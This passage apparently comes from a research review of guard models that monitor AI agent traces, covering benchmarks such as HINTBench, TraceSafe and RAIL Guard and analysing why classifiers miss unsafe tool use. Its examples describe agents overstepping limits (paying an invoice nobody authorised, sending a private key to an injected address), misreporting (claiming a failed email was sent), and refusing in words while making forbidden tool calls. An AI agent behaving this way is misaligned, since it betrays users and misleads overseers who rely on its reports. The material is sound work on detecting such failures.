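Hong and colleagues compared *TRACE* with ordinary fine-tuning and with MAGE, which keeps a 512-token written memory and updates it during the run. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, *TRACE* reached 91.6% accuracy on ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 agent records, against 83.1% for MAGE and 80.2% for fine-tuning. On R-Judge, where the average record has only two or three turns, the three methods were within about one percentage point of each other (93.4%, 92.6% and 92.4%). This is consistent with *TRACE* helping mainly on longer records, although the two sets also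 differ in other ways.

To test the effect of length directly, the team took 200 texts of more than 8,000 words from the LongSafety benchmark and split them into paragraphs of about 100 words. A language model scored how relevant each paragraph was to the safety problem. The team then rebuilt the texts at eight lengths, with the most relevant paragraphs first. As the texts grew to 8,000 words and beyond, the benchmark's safety score fell from about 79% to 76% for *TRACE* and from about 78% to 55% for MAGE, while fine-tuning ended below 50%.

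The longest texts, at 8,000 words or around 10,700 tokens, are close in size to the 33-step trace. But sorting by relevance puts the important paragraphs together at the beginning, followed by padding. The experiment is good evidence that padding does little harm to *TRACE*, but weaker evidence that the method can connect a request at step 1 with a payment at step 33.

Removing the compressed evidence cut accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop is weaker evidence for the compressor than it looks, because the reader's own weights never change, so without the compressor almost nothing in the system has been trained for the task. A fairer comparison would have used a reader with a comparable amount of training and no compressor.

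*TRACE* needs the completed trace, so in its present form it is suited to measurement, not blocking. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that people can't read the 16 vectors, which makes a verdict harder to audit. A reviewer would have to go back to the trace to find out why the method flagged the invoice run.

### How false alarms add up over steps

Judging each step separately keeps the inputs short, but it gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake, since one flagged step is enough to flag the trace. Let f be the false alarm rate per step and n the number of steps in a safe trace. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging the trace is

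1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a classifier has a 1% false alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 33-step trace is 1 − 0.99³³, or 28%. To keep the rate for the whole trace at 1%, the classifier could raise a false alarm on only 0.03% of steps, about one in 3,300.

Few classifiers come close to that. Meta reported a false alarm rate of 4.0% for Llama Guard 3 on ordinary English answers. At that rate, 74% of safe 33-step traces would receive at least one flag. Even at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reports for auto mode's two-stage check on tool calls, 12% of these traces would receive at least one.

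Independence is a strong assumption, however, because steps in the same trace share a user, a subject and a set of tools. If the guard also reads the earlier steps as context, a phrase that set off a false alarm at step 5 is still in the input at step 6. In the extreme case, the guard wrongly flags either every step of a safe trace or none, so a 1% false-alarm rate per step is also a 1% rate per trace.

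Real errors probably lie between the two cases. Suppose one safe trace in ten is about computer security, and the guard wrongly flags 10% of the steps in those traces and none in the others. The average is still 1% per step, but 97% of the security traces get at least one flag (1 − 0.9³³), which is 9.7% of all safe traces. That is much lower than 28%, and all the false alarms fall on people doing security work, but an operator could not learn either fact from the average rate alone.

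Correlation also affects how much evidence repeated flags provide, since five flags in one trace may come from the same misunderstanding repeated five times. A developer could require two flagged steps before flagging a trace, which would cut the false alarm rate from 28% to about 4% if false alarms were independent. But the invoice run has only one unsafe step, so this rule would miss it unless the guard also raised a false alarm on another step. Judging the whole trace once avoids accumulating false alarms across steps, but the input is longer and the label doesn't identify which step is unsafe.

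### Flagging a trace and finding the risky step

*HINTBench* tests both tasks on the same traces, which cover failures that arise without an attacker or a malicious user. The first version had 629 traces, 523 of them risky, with an average of 33 steps. Wang and colleagues later revised the set to 596 traces averaging 24 steps, and the results below come from that version. They count every message as a step, so an action and its result are two steps.

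Most of the traces are synthetic. The team generated 400 risky and 136 safe ones from 30 simulated environments, and reconstructed another 60 from patterns found in audits of office agents. Annotators marked each risky step and assigned it to one of five types: exceeding what the user authorised, attempting something the agent's tools don't support, stating a fact without evidence, skipping a required check, or losing track of what has happened. In one trace, the mail server returns an error, but the agent tells the user the email was sent. The invoice payment would belong to the first type, whose standard example is an agent that books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison.

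The table gives results for the 536 synthetic traces. Balanced accuracy, and the recall and specificity of ShieldAgent, are calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.5% | 91.2% | 51% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.3% | 100% | 51% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.3% | 100% | 50% | 21% |
| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 25.7% | 53% | 53% |
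| AgentDoG (Llama 8B) | 91.5% | 14.0% | 53% | 52% |
| AgentDoG (Qwen 7B) | 95.8% | 7.4% | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 75.7% | 82% | 80% |
| Human reviewers | 94.5% | 89.0% | 92% | 91% |
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 43% |

None of the six guards does much better than chance. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10.5% of the risky traces and 8.8% of the safe ones. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG, both built for agents, flagged most of the safe traces as well as most of the risky ones. The Qwen version of AgentDoG had the highest plain accuracy, 73%, but a detector that labeled every trace unsafe would have scored 75%.

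The gap between the guards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is partly due to the test's set-up. The general-purpose models received a prompt that described all five types of failure and told them to lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt. The guards ran with their own standard prompts, and Llama Guard's categories include neither unauthorised bookings nor false reports of success. The test therefore shows how the guards perform as supplied, not how well they could perform if adapted.

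Finding the risky step is harder than flagging the trace, even for the strongest models. An answer counted as correct if it was within three messages of the marked one, a generous margin in a trace of 24 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 59% on this task, compared with 90% for human reviewers. When the answer also had to name the correct type from a list of five, the model's F1 fell to 46%. With a finer list of twelve types, no model reached 37%, and the human reviewers scored 73%. Some of that last drop may be due to the labels, because a step can fit two types and the prompts didn't fully explain which one the annotators prioritized. The test excluded the guards because their standard output can't identify a step.

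Wang and colleagues also simulated live monitoring by cutting each risky trace off just after its first risky action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 88% of the complete risky traces but only 40% of the shortened ones, and the best model, GPT-5.5, flagged 45%. Later messages evidently supply much of the evidence, because they reveal the action's consequences or further mistakes by the agent. A classifier that blocks actions has to decide without that evidence. Chen and colleagues likewise found in *TraceSafe* that later steps can be easier to judge.

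The shortened traces also help to explain Llama Guard's low score. Llama Guard is instructed to assess only the last message, so it could overlook a mistake in the middle of a complete trace. The shortened traces end with the risky action, so the instruction covers it, but Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6.5% of them.

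## Harmful content and unsafe tool use

Llama Guard 3's low score on the shortened *HINTBench* traces suggests that choosing the right unit of judgement is not enough. Some messages are harmful as worded, but an action can also be unsafe because of how it relates to the rest of the trace, so the same words may be safe in one trace and unsafe in another.

### Two forms of evidence

Jiao and Anderson distinguish two kinds of evidence that a trace is unsafe. Harmful content is harm expressed in the words of a request, message or action. In unsafe tool use, an action does not match the tool it calls, the permission it relies on, or the source of the instruction it follows, though its wording may be harmless.

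One classification divides the hazards in existing collections of agent traces into ten families. Six depend on tool use, and they include unauthorised actions, data leaks and destructive operations. Three depend on content: harmful requests, harmful code or text that the agent produces, and deception. The tenth, fraud, can involve both. The distinction between content and tool use is not always clear. An agent in *HINTBench* deceived the user by reporting a failed email as sent, but only the earlier tool result shows that the report was false.

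Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, draw a similar line in symbols. For an action a, let out(a) be the text the model writes. Content harm is a function of that text alone, h(out(a)). Let auth(a) be the authority the action uses and A the authority the user granted. The action goes too far when

auth(a) ⊄ A,

that is, when it uses some authority outside the grant. In the invoice run, A covers reading an invoice and auth(a) is sending money, so the payment fails this test however the agent words the call. Li and Zhao treat an instruction from an untrusted source as a separate way for an action to be harmful.

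*ToolSafe* (2026) also checks whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action is linked to a third-party attack. The invoice payment involved a harmless request and no attacker, so a guard for agents also has to check whether the action was permitted.

### Four cases

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a program that locks strangers' files and demands a ransom. This message alone contains enough evidence for a guard to classify the request as harmful, and the harm fits the categories Llama Guard was designed to cover.

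Whether the invoice payment is safe depends on whether the user permitted it, and the evidence is partly in the request and partly in a later call. Jiao and Anderson describe a similar trace in which a patient asks for help optimising a neural implant's settings. The agent reads reports of headaches and muscle twitching, then changes the stimulation level, pulse duration and frequency without asking. Llama Guard 3's score for "unsafe" peaked at 0.47, just below the threshold, and Qwen3Guard's stayed at 0.00. Jiao and Anderson chose this trace partly because both guards had missed it, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

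The third case is the command `rm -rf output`, which deletes the folder "output" and everything in it. The folder could hold temporary files that a program can recreate in a minute, or the only copy of a year's measurements, and the trace may not record which. Yang (2026) objects in *AgentTrust* that Llama Guard's verdict on a deletion command depends on the surrounding text rather than on the fact that the action is irreversible. But a guard needs the surrounding text to distinguish these two situations, because the deletion is irreversible in both and harmful only in the second.

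Suppose a user asks an agent to back up a server. The agent opens a notes file, finds an address there and sends the server's private key to it. Anyone with the key may be able to log in. The user might have wanted the key sent if they had typed the address themselves, so whether sending it is harmful depends on where the address came from. In a comparable trace, which Jiao and Anderson chose for the same reason as the implant trace, a note told the agent to email a week of search history to an outside address. Llama Guard 3's score crossed the threshold while the agent was retrieving the history but fell to 0.15 when the agent sent it.

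A text classifier can react to a phrase like "private key", but harmless actions can contain such phrases and harmful ones can lack them. *StepGuard* (2026) presents a guard trained to check individual tool calls. Its error analysis found that the guard could put too much weight on sensitive tool names and suspicious context without fully accounting for whether the action was permitted. Such a guard may block a backup the user asked for and still allow an unauthorized invoice payment that is plainly worded.

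### The argument for text labels

The argument that text labels are enough for agents has three premises: the harm an agent does is visible in text, the guard processes that text, and the guard's label reflects the text it processed. The malware request satisfies all three, or nearly all. The other cases cast doubt on different premises.

| Case | Does the harm show in words? | Does the guard read those words? | Does the label report it? |
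|---|---|---|---|
| Malware request | Yes, in one message | Yes | Usually |
| Invoice payment | Only across several messages | Only if the input includes the request and the call | Doubtful, as no standard category covers it |
| Deletion command | Only if the trace records what the folder holds | Only if the input includes that record | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Private key | Only across several messages | Only if the input preserves the source of the address | Uncertain, as the wording is sensitive either way |

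Text-level classifiers assume that harm is visible in the text. This assumption is weakest for a deletion command, because whether it is harmful can depend on the state of the system. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested classifiers that can't see that state, using 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful. In one, an agent logs an event and waits for someone to review it while a program encrypts the files on a company server. Llama Guard 4 received only the action and flagged none of the 24, though it flagged three of six openly destructive actions.

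Llama Guard's general weakness on agent actions can't fully explain the result, because a general-purpose model, Llama 3.3 70B, also caught none of the 24 harmful actions when Choi and Kwon had it judge them from a written policy and the action alone. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 24 correct interventions. When it also received the current state of the system, it caught all 24 harmful actions with no false alarms. The missing state evidently mattered a great deal, but the sample is small, and many of the harmful actions are failures to act, which is a different problem from a deletion. Choi and Kwon regard the perfect score as an upper bound. They did not give Llama Guard the same state information, so their test doesn't show whether Llama Guard could have used it.

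Failures to act are difficult to detect for any classifier that looks for bad messages, because a missing action leaves no message to label. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* observes that existing guards mostly check whether the agent is performing a forbidden action. An agent that fails to warn the user when it should may pass that check at every step.

Li and Zhao reject this premise. They argue that no function of an action's text can decide whether the action is harmful, which is right if the text is a bare call such as `delete_user(7731)`. They also make the much stronger claim that the granted authority is absent from what the model reads. This is wrong for the invoice run, where the trace includes the user's request and a careful reader can see that it doesn't cover a payment. It is more plausible for the deletion command, where permission may depend on an unwritten company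 rule. Li and Zhao list as an open problem how much of a user's grant a system can infer and how much the user has to declare.

One way to study this disagreement is to keep the trace the same and change only the permissions. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses such examples to develop a guard that follows policies written by its users. For the invoice run, one policy might let the agent pay any invoice that matches its purchase order, while another might forbid payments without a request, so the correct label would depend on the policy. The 4B version of the guard labelled 89.3% of one test set correctly and 71.8% of another. These results suggest that a text model can learn to apply permissions that appear in its input, although overall accuracy doesn't measure how often a guard labels the same trace correctly under both policies.

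**The guard reads those words.** The private key case depends on this premise. If the developer has labeled the notes "user", the guard can't tell that the address came from a tool. The question in the prompt may also direct the guard away from the evidence. In *AgentDoG* (2026), the Llama Guard prompt's question is about "unsafe content", and a payment is not obviously content. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) says that guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma treat safety as a property of text in isolation. This is a little too strong for Llama Guard, which can use earlier messages as context, but it fairly describes the harms in its policy.

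A guard labels a trace based on its input text. It could still give safe and unsafe traces the same label, even if that text contained all the evidence needed to tell them apart and the guard distinguished them internally.

### Pairs that differ only in a tool schema

A guard may miss an unsafe trace because it doesn't detect what makes the trace unsafe, or because it detects this but doesn't use it in the label. To find out which, Jiao and Anderson assembled pairs of traces, one safe and one unsafe, that were otherwise as similar as possible.

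The tool-use pairs come from *TraceSafe*, whose unsafe traces are altered versions of safe ones. In four of its twelve categories, the alteration affects only a tool schema, so all messages and the final action are identical byte for byte. Jiao and Anderson used the two of these categories that only remove information, taking 90 pairs from each, or 180 in total. They left out the two that add text because one of them adds an instruction that is itself harmful content. The first category they used deletes parameter types and default values from the schema of the tool the agent calls. The second removes units or formats, or shortens parameter names and deletes their descriptions.

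In one pair, the user hands over their Twitter login so that the agent can post a summary. The eight messages and the 31 other tool schemas are the same. Only this schema changes:

```text
Safe trace:    authenticate_twitter(username: string, password: string)
               username: Username of the user.
               password: Password of the user.

Unsafe trace:  authenticate_twitter(u: string, p: string)
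               (no descriptions)
```

The agent sends the password in both traces. In the unsafe trace, the schema does not distinguish the parameter for a public name from the parameter for a secret.

The 258 content pairs come from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of agent runs with simulated users and tools. An evaluator had scored each run from 0 (no risk) to −10 on five kinds of risk. The two runs in each pair share a scenario and tools, but the safe run scores 0 on all five risks while the unsafe run scores below 0 on content safety. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a drone for aggressive use, and the agent refuses in the safe run and answers in the unsafe run. The two texts can't be identical, since the agent's words make one of them harmful, but in a typical pair they are almost equal in length.

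Jiao and Anderson tested three guards: Llama Guard 3 8B, Qwen3Guard 4B and AgentDoG 4B. They scored each trace by the difference between the guard's logits for "unsafe" and "safe", then measured how often the unsafe member of a pair had the higher score. Let τᵢ⁺ be the unsafe member of pair i, τᵢ⁻ the safe member, g the score and N the number of pairs. Rank accuracy is

R(g) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ 1{g(τᵢ⁺) > g(τᵢ⁻)} + ½ · 1{g(τᵢ⁺) = g(τᵢ⁻)} ],

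where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if a guard scored the unsafe trace higher in 85 of the 180 pairs, lower in 90 and equal in 5, its rank accuracy would be (85 + 2.5)/180, or 0.49. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. No threshold is involved, so a guard can't score badly merely because its threshold is too high.

All three guards had a rank accuracy above 0.7 on the content pairs but were at or below chance on the tool-use pairs. This includes AgentDoG, which its developers trained on agent traces.

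### What the guards' internal states contain

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. Jiao and Anderson took the vector at the last token of each trace, since that position can draw on everything before it. They then estimated a direction by averaging the differences between unsafe and safe members over the pairs:

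v = Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / ‖Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)‖.

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the vectors for the two traces in pair i, and the denominator scales the result to length 1. The internal score of a new trace with vector h is v · h, which measures how far the trace lies in the unsafe direction. Jiao and Anderson estimated v on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the held-out fifth until they had tested every pair.

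With this score, rank accuracy on the tool-use pairs reached 0.94 inside the guards and 0.98 inside general-purpose models from the same families. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the last layer, which produces the label. The guards' vectors therefore contained a difference between the examples in each pair that their outputs didn't show.

The direction might have responded to any damaged schema, whether or not it mattered. To check this, Jiao and Anderson made a control version of each trace, in which they applied the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. They chose a tool with a schema of similar length and position in the list. For the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, they compared the versions at its best layer:

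| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Called tool edited, against the original | 0.981 |
| Uncalled tool edited, against the original | 0.544 |
| Called tool edited, against uncalled tool edited | 0.956 |

With 180 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 0.43 and 0.57, so the middle figure is no better than chance. The direction rarely responds to a tool's damaged schema unless the agent calls that tool. This requires the model to link a schema near the start of the text with a call near the end.

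This is strong evidence that the information is present, but weaker evidence that the guards represent the traces as dangerous. The edit didn't change the call itself, so where the edit shortened parameter names, the names in the call may no longer match the schema. The direction could reflect that mismatch rather than harm, and the control doesn't rule this out. Llama Guard also has no category for badly documented tools, so "safe" may be the correct label under its own policy. Finally, Jiao and Anderson used labelled pairs to find the internal direction, while the guards produced their outputs without those pairs.

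Nobody re-ran the agents after the edits, so "unsafe" refers to the hazard *TraceSafe* assigns to the schema, and no tool is known to have failed. The experiment also covers only two kinds of missing information and three guards. None of the pairs changes what the user permitted or where an instruction came from, so the experiment doesn't directly test the invoice payment or private key cases.

### Two nearly unrelated directions

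Training a guard on harmful content might also help it detect unsafe tool use if both harms had the same internal direction. To test whether they do, Jiao and Anderson estimated a direction for each harm and measured the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they're at right angles.

In both general-purpose models, the cosine between the two harms' directions stayed near zero through most layers. Noisy estimates could also produce a cosine near zero, so the researchers split each harm's pairs in half and compared the directions estimated from each half. These agreed well, with cosines of up to 0.81 in the Qwen model and 0.87 in the Llama model. Two random directions in such large spaces would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The directions also transferred poorly in all three guards, where each direction ranked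 the other harm's pairs less accurately than its own.

This geometry may help explain the guards' outputs. The difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits measures position along one fixed direction in the last layer. In all three guards, that direction was clearly aligned with the direction for harmful content, but barely more aligned with the direction for unsafe tool use than a random direction would be. Jiao and Anderson describe this pattern without claiming that it causes the guards' outputs.

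The two sets of pairs come from different collections, which might explain some of the separation. Jiao and Anderson therefore repeated the transfer test within *ATBench*, using 250 unsafe traces whose evidence arrived through a tool, 69 unsafe traces with openly harmful content, and 503 safe traces. They first removed the direction that separated all unsafe traces from safe ones. Each remaining readout had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own type of harm and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other type. The low transfer scores are weaker evidence of separation than they look, because removing the shared difference tends to leave the two groups pointing in opposite directions, which pushes the scores below 0.5.

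Training a guard on examples of harmful requests may therefore do little to help it detect unauthorised payments. Jiao and Anderson later built a detector, TACIT, that reads both kinds of evidence from a model's internal states.

### Checking the text and checking the tool call

Checking an agent's words would stop most unsafe tool calls if those words predicted its actions. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested this idea in *RAIL Guard* with 400 scenarios covering payments, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. They work for Responsible AI Labs and built the system they evaluated.

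Four models ran the scenarios under four conditions. In the first, nothing checked the agent. In the second, an evaluator checked the agent's text and blocked its tools if the text failed. In the third, the evaluator checked each proposed tool call along with its arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. In the fourth, the agent could also revise its plan after a blocked call. The table gives the share of unsafe tool executions.

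| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Tool call and revised plan | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The text check cut Claude's unsafe rate by 70%, but cut the other three models' rates by only 8% to 17%. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it also tends not to call the tool. The other models' text did not reliably predict their tool use.

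On average, checking tool calls was barely better than checking text, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.744). Tool-call checks worked better for every model except Claude, for which text checks worked better. Without Claude, the average unsafe rate was 10.0% with text checks and 8.0% with tool-call checks.

The rates probably cover 250 scenarios per model, because every single-model rate in the table matches a whole number of runs out of 250, whereas 2.4% of 400 is not a whole number. If so, Claude's unsafe runs fell from 20 to 6 with text checks, while Gemini's fell only from 24 to 22. Claude's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but with counts this small, the differences between the text check and no check for the other models could be. The evaluator is also a model, and Verma and colleagues have not yet compared its scores with human judgements.

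They found only one run in 1,600 in which a model refused in words while making an unsafe call, so in nearly all the unsafe runs the text contained no refusal that could alert a reader. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found such contradictions far more often. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in words but attempted a forbidden call in 21% of runs, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across six models, 219 cases remained even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised.

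The two studies used different scenarios and definitions. Cartagena and Teixeira chose requests that press for forbidden actions and scored the model's final message, after all its tool calls, so an agent that fetched confidential records and then declined to share them would count as a contradiction. Verma and colleagues counted only refusals made at the same time as the call. In either case, a guard that labels only the agent's closing words would be given a refusal and could miss the call.

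Both studies suggest that Claude's text predicts its actions better than GPT-5.2's does. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, Cartagena and Teixeira found that 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. How well text predicts actions can also change between versions of a model. In Verma and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.3 failed checks on written answers less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%), but its rate of unsafe tool use was twice as high. A developer who relies on text checks would have to retest them against the agent's tool calls after every model update.

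## What guard models miss in tool-calling traces

Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) left open in *R-Judge* whether classifiers such as Llama Guard would work on agents. They collected 569 short records of agent runs, 52.7% of them unsafe, and asked 11 general-purpose language models to analyse each record and then label it. In one record, a user leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too.

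Only GPT-4o did clearly better than random guessing, with an F1 of 74% compared with 51% for guessing. This is a modest result, because a model that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 69%. GPT-4o's errors depended on whether the record involved an attacker's planted instructions. When it did, GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsafe records but cleared only 42% of the safe ones. When there was no attacker, it caught 72% of the unsafe records and cleared 89% of the safe ones.

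Yuan and colleagues did not include guard models in their main comparison. Their records averaged only 2.6 turns and differed from one another in many ways, so it was hard to tell from a wrong label what the model had missed.

### Twelve faults inserted by code

Chen and colleagues inserted one known fault into each of a set of safe traces, which made the cause of a miss easier to see. To get the safe traces, they had five models run the multi-step tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well models use tools, and kept only the runs in which every call executed correctly.

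A program then went through each run and checked, at the agent's first call to each tool, whether a given fault could plausibly occur there. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, made some of these checks. If the fault fitted, the program inserted it by adding, replacing or deleting fields, then cut off the rest of the trace. Language models sometimes supplied the wording of an edit, such as a believable name for a nonexistent tool, but never rewrote a trace freely. The team therefore knew what was wrong with each trace and where, without relying on a model to label it.

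The final set has 90 traces for each of 12 faults, or 1,080 in total, and the unedited runs serve as the safe traces. The team also checked ten traces per fault by hand with a cybersecurity firm. It tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards, first with a plain question about whether the trace was safe, and then with definitions of the 12 faults added to the prompt. (The paper calls these definitions a "schema", but they are unrelated to tool schemas.)

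The table gives the share of traces flagged for each fault. The averages and balanced accuracy are calculated from the 12 published columns.

| Fault | What is wrong in the trace | Llama Guard 3 8B | With definitions | GPT-5 mini | With definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a tool schema | An outsider's instruction sits in the tool's description | 3% | 4% | 79% | 59% |
| Injection in a tool result | An outsider's instruction sits in the tool's output | 2% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
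| User information leak | Personal information goes to a tool with no use for it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| API key leak | An access key goes to a tool with no use for it | 35% | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| Data leak | Internal system data goes to a tool with no use for it | 0% | 1% | 91% | 100% |
| Ambiguous argument | The schema lacks a unit, format or description | 2% | 2% | 84% | 52% |
| Invented tool | The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | 6% | 7% | 94% | 56% |
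| Invented value | The agent fills in a value the user never gave | 0% | 0% | 92% | 22% |
| Redundant argument | The agent adds a value nobody asked for | 3% | 3% | 99% | 58% |
| Missing type hint | The schema lacks a parameter's data type | 6% | 9% | 80% | 48% |
| Version conflict | The tool list includes an outdated version | 4% | 4% | 99% | 44% |
| Description mismatch | The tool's description contradicts its name or parameters | 0% | 0% | 88% | 43% |
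| Average of the 12 faults | | 14% | 18% | 92% | 65% |
| Safe traces left unflagged | | 98% | 96% | 17% | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 56% | 57% | 55% | 58% |

The paper reports an average of 19.2% on unsafe traces for Llama Guard without definitions, but the 12 columns average 13.6%. The reported average seems to include the safe traces, which Llama Guard nearly always labelled correctly. The same mistake lowers GPT-5 mini's average from 92.1% to 86.4%.

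### What Llama Guard flagged

Llama Guard flagged every trace in which the agent leaked the user's personal information and 34.9% of those in which it leaked an API key. For each of the other ten faults, it flagged under 7% of the traces. It passed 97.5% of the safe traces. Llama Guard is instructed to assess only the last message, but this can't explain most of the misses because each trace stops at the faulty step.

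In all three leaks, the agent gives a tool information that the tool doesn't need, but the leaks differ in how sensitive the text looks. Personal information is easy to recognise, an API key is a string of characters that may or may not have a revealing name, and internal system data can look like any other tool output. Llama Guard detected 100% of the personal information leaks, 35% of the API key leaks and 0% of the internal data leaks, which suggests that it reacts more to sensitive wording than to whether the tool needs the information.

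A stronger test would include safe traces where the agent sends the same personal information to a tool that needs it, such as a passport number to an airline. If Llama Guard also flagged those, its perfect score would show only that it recognises personal information.

Other open guards also passed most traces, including the faulty ones. Without definitions, Granite Guardian and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 4% and 8% of the faulty traces on average, and each passed at least 97% of the safe ones.

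### The opposite error

GPT-5 mini flagged 92% of the faulty traces but passed only 17% of the safe ones, so its balanced accuracy was 55%, about the same as Llama Guard's 56%. The percentages for safe traces are consistent with 79 of 81 passed by Llama Guard and 15 of 88 by GPT-5 mini. With so few traces, a one-point difference is far too small to rank the two models. If a developer used them to block actions, Llama Guard would let nearly all of these faults through and GPT-5 mini would stop most of the legitimate work.

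GPT-5 mini flagged 83% of the safe traces, and some of those may contain real problems. Chen and colleagues selected the unedited runs for correct execution, so they don't guarantee that the runs are safe in every setting. But real problems probably don't explain most of the flags, because Qwen3-1.7B flagged every safe trace, which looks more like a tendency to answer "unsafe".

Chen and colleagues suggest that asking general-purpose models to evaluate safety may prime them to look for danger, and that guards may lean towards "safe" because their training included few multi-step agent runs. Both explanations are plausible, but not all guards lean towards "safe". Google's commercial guardrail service, which the study counts as a specialised guard, flagged 91% of the faulty traces and 80% of the safe ones.

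The abstract of *TraceSafe* says that general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised guards, but the results without definitions don't support this. Most of the general-purpose models had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 56%, and Llama Guard was at the top of that range. One clear exception was gpt-oss-120b, at 59%, but it was also used to help decide where to insert the faults, which may have given it an advantage. Tests that asked for the type of fault support the claim better, but most of the guards couldn't be included in them because their output format is fixed.

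### Definitions and the form of the question

Inan and colleagues' experiments left open whether Llama Guard can use a description alone to apply a category far from its training. For most of the 12 faults, the definitions weren't enough. They raised its detection of API key leaks from 35% to 82%, probably because these leaks resemble the privacy violations in its training, but none of the other 11 detection rates rose by more than three percentage points.

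Granite Guardian, which IBM designed to accept custom categories, gained much more from the definitions. Its detection of injections in tool results rose from 9% to 85%, and its detection of redundant arguments rose from 1% to 42%. However, the share of safe traces it passed fell from 99% to 86%. The definitions made GPT-5 mini flag less, so it passed half of the safe traces instead of 17% but caught fewer faults.

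Chen and colleagues also replaced the safe-or-unsafe question with a choice of five answers: safe, injection, privacy leak, hallucination or inconsistent interface. Qwen3-14B had labelled only 10% of the safe traces correctly when given definitions and the safe-or-unsafe question. With five answers, it labelled 84% of the safe traces and 83% of the faulty ones correctly.

The team concludes that more detailed categories help, but only the four Qwen3 models made large gains. GPT-5 mini went to the opposite extreme, correctly labelling 88% of the safe traces but only about 10% of the faulty ones. A developer who prompts a general-purpose model to judge traces would therefore have to test the exact wording of the question as well as the model.

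When the models chose from 13 answers, one for each fault and one for "safe", they rarely mistook one fault for another. When they were wrong about a faulty trace, they usually called it safe. They called 68% of the traces with an invented value safe, and 56% of those with a version conflict.

### Is structured data the bottleneck?

Tool calls and schemas are usually in JSON, a format of nested names and values. Chen and colleagues argue that guards mainly struggle to understand such data, and that general safety training matters less. They base this on correlations between the models' F1 on *TraceSafe* and their scores on other tests.

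The correlation was 0.79 with a test of finding unsupported statements about structured data, and 0.63 with a coding test. It was only 0.05 with StrongREJECT, which in this case measured how well a model resists attempts to make it answer harmful requests.

A correlation over so few models is imprecise. If r is the correlation and n the number of models, a common approximation gives the 95% range as

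tanh(artanh r ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)).

With 13 general-purpose models, a correlation of 0.79 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.93. The correlation of 0.05 between resisting harmful requests and judging traces would have an interval of −0.52 to 0.58, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong link between the two. The models also aren't independent, since five of the 13 come from Alibaba's Qwen family.

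If *TraceSafe* calculated F1 for the "unsafe" class, the correlations also partly reflect how readily a model flags traces. On 1,080 faulty traces and 90 safe ones, a model that flagged everything would have an F1 of 96% for that class. The structured-data test and *TraceSafe* both require a model to detect when one piece of text contradicts another, and that shared skill could produce the correlation even if JSON caused no difficulty.

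Jiao and Anderson's matched pairs of traces also count against the idea that guards can't read the data, at least for missing type hints and ambiguous arguments. The guards' internal states distinguished damaged schemas from intact ones, although their labels didn't. A more direct test would give a guard each trace twice, once in JSON and once with the same facts in plain sentences.

### Why longer traces did not hurt

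Average accuracy stayed roughly level for traces of up to about 22,000 characters and rose for the longest ones. Models also did better on traces with 15 or more steps than on traces with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that tool schemas take up most of a short trace, while the agent's behaviour makes up a larger share of a longer one, which makes an odd action easier to notice.

However, the editing method puts the faulty step at the end of every trace, so a longer trace has more text before the fault but none after it. The models may also do better on faults close to the end. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason the models catch injections in tool results more often than the subtler faults in tool schemas, which sit near the beginning. The result is encouraging for a guard that checks each action as the agent proposes it, but it is much weaker evidence for a guard that reads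 a finished trace and has to find one bad step in the middle.

Short and long traces may also contain different mixes of faults, because the program could insert a fault only where it fitted. Comparing the same fault in traces of several lengths would remove that uncertainty.

### Guards on six sets of traces

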